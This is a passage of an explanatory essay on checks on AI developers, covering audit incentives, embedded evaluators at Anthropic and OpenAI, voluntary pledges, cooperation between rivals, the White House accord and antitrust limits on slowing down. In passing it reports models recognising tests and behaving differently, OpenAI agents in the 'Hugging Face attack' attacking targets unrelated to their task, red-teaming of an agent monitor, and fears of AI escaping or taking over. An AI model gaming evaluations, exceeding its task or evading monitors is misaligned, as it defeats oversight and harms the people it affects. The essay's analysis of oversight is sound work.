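False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit and only 7% above it. The rechecks found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This modest fall came mostly from the dirtiest factories, which could expect the harshest penalties.

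In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so better auditors don't explain the result. In Gujarat, at least, most of the bias disappeared when the incentives changed, although some psychologists have argued that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests cannot be impartial even if they try.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, though other evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. About 30% of factories submitted no audit in a typical year, and adjusting for this reduces the estimated fall in false reports from 23 percentage points to 19. The arrangement also lasted only two years, and the researchers raised the money for it.

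The experiment removed only the auditors' reward for lying, so the factories could still save money by polluting. The result is good evidence that a substitute can improve a company's conduct without removing its profit motive. But the regulator in Gujarat was also willing to punish. In the year before the experiment, it cited about a quarter of the factories for violations and cut off the utilities of about 10%. If it had ignored the audits, more honest reports might not have led to cleaner air.

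### What is harder to measure in AI

Two engineers can test the same chimney with the same equipment and expect similar numbers, and the law sets the limit at 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. Many important questions about AI have no comparable test or limit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, spent part of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. One measure gave 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. A second team could honestly reach a different answer, so a conflicting recheck would not prove that the first auditor had lied.

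The limit can also be uncertain, and the developer may have written it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Timing is another difficulty. A factory that knows when the auditor is coming can run its filters only on that day, which is one reason for surprise visits. Some AI models can recognise a test from its content and behave differently, so surprise alone doesn't help. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason why testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive or resist the people overseeing them, adds that such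 a test could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

However, some questions about developers are as factual as a pollution reading. An auditor can find out whether the company ran the tests it promised, how long they lasted, and whether its monitoring covered every model in internal use. The approach that worked in Gujarat suits these questions best, and they cover the kind of failure the two OpenAI employees warned about.

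### Anthropic's terms for METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that this had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. It can, however, require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and weaker rights to publish.

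Amodei described the evaluators' role as checking that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess its models. The role doesn't include approving releases, so METR can delay a launch only by persuading someone with the authority to do so.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of AI research, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. When METR published the results in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

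That is a reasonable concern, but a company could also use it as an excuse to hide something embarrassing, and readers can't tell from the published text which happened. However, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know that they have to take much of the argument on trust.

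METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. It disagreed with the company about the warning threshold, and METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. This is encouraging, but METR did not claim in either case that the models were too dangerous to use. We don't know how either side would behave if a report threatened a launch worth billions of dollars.

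### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. It went further in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on site, in which its staff will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, tests or internal use.

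The four assessors investigate and publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI also still decides whether to release a model. METR's policy of taking no funding from the leading developers applies to this work too. The independence of the other three depends partly on whether OpenAI pays them and, if so, how much of their income it provides.

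On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of that pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI acted voluntarily. He also thinks it plausible that the programme meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, which included working with outside evaluators.

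By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the project. The limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The public knows about the dispute because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Without that right, readers could easily have mistaken an inconclusive report for a reassuring one.

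Developers have good reasons to restrict access. Every outsider with access gives thieves another way in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Narrow access can also be productive. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

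### Can people trust the evaluators?

In September 2026, as developers began to promise more outside scrutiny, several people questioned whether the evaluators were independent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the main outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR.

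METR replied that it takes no money from the leading developers, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at these companies are well qualified to evaluate their models.

The critics' objections go beyond payment. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, lists evaluators' former jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, their free use of models, and their funding from organisations focused on existential risk. Mills adds that evaluators and AI companies share some of the same investors and funders. Gyges (2026), the most severe critic, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and many of METR's people would be too close to Anthropic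 to act as its financial auditors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

METR's refusal of funding answers the complaint about payment well, but it doesn't address friendships or the hope of a future job. Disclosing conflicts of interest and making people wait before they move between evaluators and AI companies would help, and OpenAI's agreements provide for both. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because a company that has invited an evaluator in can withdraw access when the evaluator becomes most inconvenient. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety group SaferAI, made a similar complaint that the companies' voluntary transparency is "only based on their goodwill".

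Some of the distrust also benefits the people who express it. A rival developer has a commercial reason to reject an evaluator close to Anthropic, and consultants who want the work have a reason to say that existing evaluators do it badly. Eric Syphard of Booz Allen, a contractor that evaluates AI for its own clients, complains that many tests focus on performance and neglect matters such as how often a model creates security flaws. He may well be right. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

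### Comparing the remedies

The FRONTIER Act would let developers shop for a lenient auditor among those with a licence. Having a third party assign auditors would prevent this, but a government agency making the assignments may come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISSI, a supposedly independent US centre for AI safety in the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to the White House. Drawing auditors by lot, as in Gujarat, would give officials less room for favouritism, though they would still decide who was on the list. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to draw from. AI may have fewer, since OpenAI and Anthropic both turned to METR.

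With pooled funding, an auditor's fee doesn't depend on what she reports. A compulsory levy on developers could easily fund the pool. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, roughly nine hours of Anthropic's revenue. A levy would also make evaluators less dependent on a few donors with strong views about AI. Auditors paid from a pool could assess competing companies on equal terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has already examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month.

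Neither change is enough without rechecks. Once somebody else chooses and pays the auditor in the earlier example, she has no future work to protect, but the developer could still bribe her firm, perhaps with a generous consulting contract. With a 5% chance of discovery, any bribe above $1 million would be worth taking. The developer in the release example gained $5 million by skipping its tests, so it could afford one. Rechecking a fifth of the reports would raise the smallest bribe worth taking to $4 million, and rechecking 30% would raise it to $6 million, more than the developer would gain. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform depended on each other. Rechecks are a weak deterrent while leniency still wins clients, and random assignment helps little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an audit.

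Rechecks of AI audits should focus on facts that two honest teams would agree on, such as which tests a company ran. Paying evaluators to agree with a second team about something as uncertain as the pace of AI research would reward them for guessing that team's answer.

Making auditors liable for bad work increases *L*, the amount they lose if someone discovers a false report. Liability has limits, though. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts even though investors could sue it. In 2002 Congress put the auditors of listed companies under a new oversight body and restricted the other services they could sell to clients. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and Congress did not require them to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the securities regulator had recommended this.

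Liability would be harder to apply to AI evaluators, because a court needs an accepted standard of good work to tell negligence from an honest mistake. A small nonprofit also couldn't pay for a catastrophe it failed to predict. If it faced ruin for every missed danger and no penalty for a false alarm, it would have a reason to call every model unsafe or refuse the work. Liability therefore makes most sense for plain falsehoods, such as certifying tests the auditor never examined.

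A duty to publish makes it harder for a developer to hide an unfavourable report, and lets outsiders compare an auditor's judgements with what happens later. Developers will still want to keep some technical details secret, sometimes rightly. A law could settle many disputes over secrecy by requiring the auditor to publish her conclusions and give the full evidence, including anything the developer redacted, to a regulator with the power to delay a release. The auditors in Gujarat sent their reports to an agency that could cut off a factory's electricity, whereas METR published its findings about Anthropic for readers who could not see most of the best evidence.

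## Professional norms, voluntary pledges and agreements between rivals

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and no law would stop the company from withdrawing the invitation. Many other limits on AI developers are just as informal, depending on other people's disapproval, a company's promises, or an understanding between companies.

A *norm* is conduct that a group expects of its members and enforces through approval or shame. A *pledge* is one developer's public promise. An *agreement* is a set of promises in which each developer holds back as long as the others do. In the release example, a norm might make testers ashamed to approve a model before they had finished testing it. A pledge might commit the firm to six weeks of testing. Under an agreement, the firm and its rival would both test for six weeks, and either could stop early if the other did. In every case,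 early release would still earn the firm an extra $10 million, and no official would fine it. The firm will wait only if its own people refuse to rush, or if customers, staff or rivals would make rushing cost more than it earns.

### Licensing developers like doctors

One proposal would protect developers who refuse to do unethical work by making AI development a licensed profession, modelled on medicine. Anyone building medium- or high-risk systems would need a licence. A national body would keep a register and write a code of conduct, and people who broke the code could lose their licences. Suppose an engineer discovers that her company's hiring software discriminates against minorities, and that correcting it would make the product perform worse. Without licensing, she can tell her manager, but he may ignore her or replace her with someone more compliant. With it, she could refuse with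 little fear for her job, because any replacement would have to follow the same code. Supporters say licensing would also ease the pressure on companies, since none of them could find people to do the unethical work.

This argument works only if almost everyone follows the code. Suppose 20 engineers could do the job, and each has an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.8^20, or about 1%, so the company will almost certainly find someone. Even if each had a 99% chance of refusing, the company would still find someone 18% of the time. Work that needs a team is easier to block. If the company needed five of the 20, and each had an 80% chance of refusing, it would find them only 37% of the time. The most powerful models take large teams to build, so their staff together have more influence than a lone engineer. They may lose some of that influence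 as AI does more of the work of building AI.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gives reasons to doubt that AI can copy medicine's success. At least 84 initiatives had by then published ethical principles for AI, and many of them closely resembled the principles of medical ethics. But medicine has four things that AI development lacks:

- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and those in private companies owe their main duty to shareholders.
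- Doctors can draw on centuries of argument about what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the people their systems affect.
- Ethics committees, professional boards and precedents turn medical principles into daily decisions. AI developers have few tested ways of deciding what "fairness" requires of a particular product.
- A negligent doctor can lose her licence or face a malpractice suit. A programmer can usually keep working even if the main professional associations expel him.

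These differences are a good argument against relying on a written code alone, but a weaker one against licensing, because a licence would supply the missing penalty. Mittelstadt suggests licensing developers of high-risk systems, starting with products such as facial recognition for the police. Professional experience is harder to supply. Medicine gained some of it through atrocities. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American research rules followed the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

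The evidence on codes also favours penalties. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 105 professional software developers and 63 students ethical dilemmas from software work. Telling some of them to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading professional body, had no observable effect on their answers. A wider analysis that Mittelstadt cites found that codes reduced unethical behaviour only where organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

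Even an enforced professional code doesn't change the employer's business model. A licensed tester could refuse to approve an untested model, but she couldn't choose the launch date or what her company sells. Someone would also have to decide who counts as an AI developer, and companies might shape the code by sponsoring the body that writes it.

### Employees who object together

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The protest changed what Google did and lost it some military business. But other companies, including Palantir, took on the work, and Google dropped its ban on weapons in February 2025.

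Employees who object alone take a greater risk. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. The tester whose company cut his testing time from six weeks to four would have had nothing illegal to report. California's SB 53 now partly fills this gap for catastrophic risks, and since August 2026 European Union law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. These laws make speaking up less risky, but they don't require anyone to act on the warning.

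By July 2026, employees were addressing governments as well as their own companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures from staff of the leading AI companies, warned that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing such research. The signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan.

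Signing was fairly easy, since the statement didn't ask any company to stop anything. Still, John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. An engineer at OpenAI may want to slow down but assume that Anthropic's engineers would take advantage. Once hundreds of people at each company have signed, each group knows that the other is worried, and knows that the other is aware of its own worry.

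### Does a good reputation pay?

Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose is a well-documented case of a developer keeping a limit at commercial cost. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department of War within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic, so the government soon had another supplier. But the publicity also brought Anthropic customers, and its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. Nobody outside the company can say whether it lost money overall by refusing, and Anthropic couldn't have known that the public would react this way.

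In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), believes a good reputation can change a whole industry through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down. After a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so even a company that cares only about winning has a reason to copy what attracts them.

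In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. His larger objection is that Anthropic is racing both to raise the field's standards and to stay ahead in it. Amodei admits that a company does the most to raise others' standards when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. That is a bad trade if the practices that spread are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks they are. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back in the short term, but says it doesn't always do so.

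### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test models before release, report what the models could and couldn't do, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

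In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned each commitment into a set of criteria and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it in detail. But the public can't hold a company to a promise that outsiders can't check. In the release example, breaking a pledge to finish the tests earns the firm a net $5 million. If exposure would cost it $25 million in lost customers, the pledge deters the firm only when the chance of exposure is above 20%. If outsiders never learn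 how long the tests lasted, concern for its reputation won't deter the firm, however valuable that reputation is.

Vague wording also weakens a pledge. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other companies promised to be open about how they manage serious risks. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without publishing a safety report. It said the release was experimental, and published a short report some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise. The dispute was partly about what counts as a release, which the promise did not define.

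### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Most leading developers have also published safety frameworks, which describe the tests and precautions they will use as their models become more dangerous. Several have since revised these frameworks so that their own restraint depends on what other companies do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework says that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping its 2023 promise to pause training if its safety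 measures fell behind its models' abilities. Its new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that it made little sense to bind only Anthropic while its competitors pushed ahead.

Two serious arguments support such clauses. A careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead, and in Gan's model one developer's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. An unconditional promise can also do more harm than an honest conditional one if the company breaks it under pressure, because others may have relied on it.

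But a clause of this kind can make every company only as careful as the least careful one. Suppose a company has four rivals, and each has an independent 10% chance of dropping its safeguards in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. If the other companies have similar clauses, one rival's decision could release all of them from their commitments. The company that wants to loosen its rules also judges whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable", so it has a conflict of interest. OpenAI's requirement to announce the change is valuable because outsiders can at least dispute that judgement.

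### What makes rivals cooperate

A company that holds back only if its rivals do has half of an agreement. Askell and colleagues identify five things that make the other half more likely. Take the firm and its rival from the discussion of binding rules. If both wait, the firm gets *a* = 99, in millions of dollars. If it waits alone it gets *b* = 90, if it releases alone it gets *c* = 104, and if both release it gets *d* = 95. Let *p* be the chance, in the firm's opinion, that its rival will wait. The firm does better by waiting if

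*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Cooperation is more likely when trust is high (a larger *p*), both sides gain a lot from cooperating (a larger *a*), each loses little if the other lets it down (a larger *b*), each gains little by letting the other down (a smaller *c*), and both lose a lot if both defect (a smaller *d*).

With these numbers, trust alone achieves nothing, because releasing earns the firm 5 more whatever its rival does. Now suppose that customers would desert a firm that rushed while its rival waited, so that releasing alone earns 96. Trust then starts to matter, and each of the other factors reduces the amount required:

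| Payoffs, $ million | How sure the firm must be that its rival will wait |
| --- | --- |
| Original numbers | No level of trust is enough |
| Releasing alone earns 96, not 104 | 62.5% |
| Same, and waiting together earns 102, not 99 | 45% |
| Same as the 62.5% case, but waiting alone earns 93, not 90 | 40% |
| Same as the 62.5% case, but releasing together earns 92, not 95 | 40% |

Many proposals for AI would change one of these factors. Outside evaluators who confirm that a company is keeping its word raise *p*. Liability and fines lower *c* and *d*. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building AGI before it did, and to start assisting that project. Askell and colleagues cite this promise as a way to avoid a harmful race. A rival that believed it would have less to fear from being overtaken while finishing its tests.

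Trust also reinforces itself, because a company that visibly holds back gives its rival a reason to do the same. But one suspected breach can start a spiral of distrust. Cooperation is easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, since they can punish a breach and later forgive it. If a sudden advance in AI could give one company a permanent lead, however, its rivals would have no later chance to punish it. Cooperation is also harder in a close contest, because a small breach could decide who leads. Clear terms matter too. Askell and colleagues treat each company as either cooperating or defecting, but they recognise that real companies will often disagree about whether somebody has cheated.

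Two older industries show how much the success of self-regulation depends on what happens to companies that break the rules. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It inspects its members' plants and spreads good practice among them. The operators share a large risk, since a disaster at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The American chemical industry adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) compared the plants of companies in the programme with similar plants outside it, and found that joining raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

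Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful than Responsible Care. They suggest this is because the nuclear institute has an agreement with the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and punish operators, whereas Responsible Care had no such backing. But nuclear operators compete less fiercely than AI companies, so even the nuclear scheme may be too hopeful a model for AI.

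### Rivals call for a slowdown

In early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies met officials at the White House and left with a new voluntary framework for the most advanced models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government kept the terms private. Secret terms are a poor basis for a norm or a pledge because people can't shame a company for breaking terms they haven't read.

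The public argument changed in September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. His second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

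His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The evaluators come first because others have little reason to rely on a promise to go slowly unless someone can verify it.

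Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time, he said, were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from studying them. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gan's model depends most on the same assumption, that time makes AI safer. Amodei sees the research first-hand, but he also has an interest in the conclusion.

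The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours, according to the former US Treasury official Connor Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin, 2026). Martin still thought a slowdown might not happen. He describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without assurance that the other won't exploit it. Both were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the leaders spoke. Publicly supporting a slowdown is easier than carrying one out, and it is safe for a leader who doesn't expect one to happen.

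The media scholar Dave Karpf raised a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing its own share offering. The timing matters because if every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead, so it gives up less than a rival that hoped to overtake it. This doesn't make Amodei insincere, and his first step did bind his own company before anyone else, but it is a good reason not to let the leading company write the terms.

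By November, Amodei was asking for a law that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of development so that AI systems could not take over the whole process of improving themselves. He still thinks example and reputation work, but he no longer thinks they are enough.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

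1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

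The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and doesn't require anyone to publish the audits. It also doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI.

The accord's defenders see its lack of legal force as a merit. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised what he saw as the companies' self-policing. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Basu reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said trust and innovation don't conflict, because safety is how companies earn trust. Amodei also signed, but told reporters the accord was only "a start".

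The accord's defenders can point to more than goodwill. A board committee that receives an auditor's warning can't later say it didn't know, as senior managers at NASA could after the *Challenger* disaster. The accord also covers rivals that had never agreed to the same precautions, gives the press a standard to judge them by, and says it may make sense to turn the measures into law later. If OpenAI had had the four layers in place, the two employees who warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack might have reached someone not responsible for the release date.

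Gan asks what such an accord could do about the race itself. In the model, its audits can lower the risk by making developers do more safety research, but each developer still chooses its own speed. The table gives the results when every developer spends a larger share of its computing on safety:

| Safety research, % of computing | Capability research in a race, % of computing | Catastrophe in a race | Catastrophe under a common rule on speed |
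| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 50 | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 58.9 | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25 | 75 | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Safety research makes each extra month of delay less valuable to a racing developer, so developers respond by going faster. The accord doesn't set a safety share, and 25% would be five times the share Gan assumes for the race, so the estimate is fairly favorable to the accord. Even under this estimate, the race ends in catastrophe more than half the time.

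In this result, developers spend 25% of their computing on safety and 75% on capability research, which leaves nothing for their customers. The model allows this because it doesn't count revenue from customers during the race. A real company would need that revenue, so it would probably speed up less. If developers kept capability research at 50%, Gan's equations would give a risk of about 46%. That is lower than 53.6%, but still about eleven times the risk under a common rule with the same safety effort. In the model, then, the accord would leave most of the danger in place even if developers kept serving their customers.

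Gan doesn't model how well the controls and audits would work. If better monitoring stopped a dangerous model from escaping, the accord could lower the risk in a way the estimate leaves out. Turning the four layers into law would make them harder to ignore but would not change the developers' reasons to hurry.

### Would it be legal to slow down together?

A limit on speed that binds every rival would do far more in Gan's model, but competitors who agree on one may break the law. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, because competition usually benefits customers. If two chatbot companies agreed to delay their next models, customers might pay the same price for a worse product. Askell and colleagues answer that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on everything else. That describes shared testing standards well, but it fits a limit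 on speed less well because speed is one of the main things AI companies compete on.

Courts have been unsympathetic to professions that claim competition makes their work unsafe. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that antitrust law does not let judges ask whether competition is good or bad. AI companies would be making the same kind of argument, even if they said that a catastrophe would be far worse than an unsafe building.

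On 18 September 2026, less than a week after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind xAI's models. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will need more than similar statements to prove this, because the Supreme Court has long held that parallel behaviour doesn't by itself show an agreement. But successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so even a weak suit gives company lawyers a reason to stop their companies from meeting with rivals.

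Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not have to wait for one. Both could be right about different kinds of cooperation. American law already treats some joint research and standard-setting leniently. Under Justice Department guidance that Gan cites, courts judge qualifying projects by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Companies could probably share methods for detecting deceptive models under that rule, but an agreement to delay models would be much riskier under antitrust law. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

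Executives who meet to discuss training schedules could easily go on to discuss prices, and a broad antitrust waiver would make this harder to punish. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Such guidance can identify talks the government won't prosecute, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers.

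Gan suggests distinguishing agreements on research speed and safety standards from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. The government could also avoid the problem by setting the limit itself. Companies then wouldn't need to agree with each other, and the government could punish any company that cheated. Under an agreement, each company is as tempted to cheat as before, because a secret advance would still improve its chance of winning.

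However, American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and an American company that fears them may resist any domestic limit. Amodei's third step is meant to deal with this. In September 2026 the United States and China moved towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Either government can use a hotline to warn the other about an accident in its own country, but a hotline doesn't commit either of them to slow down.
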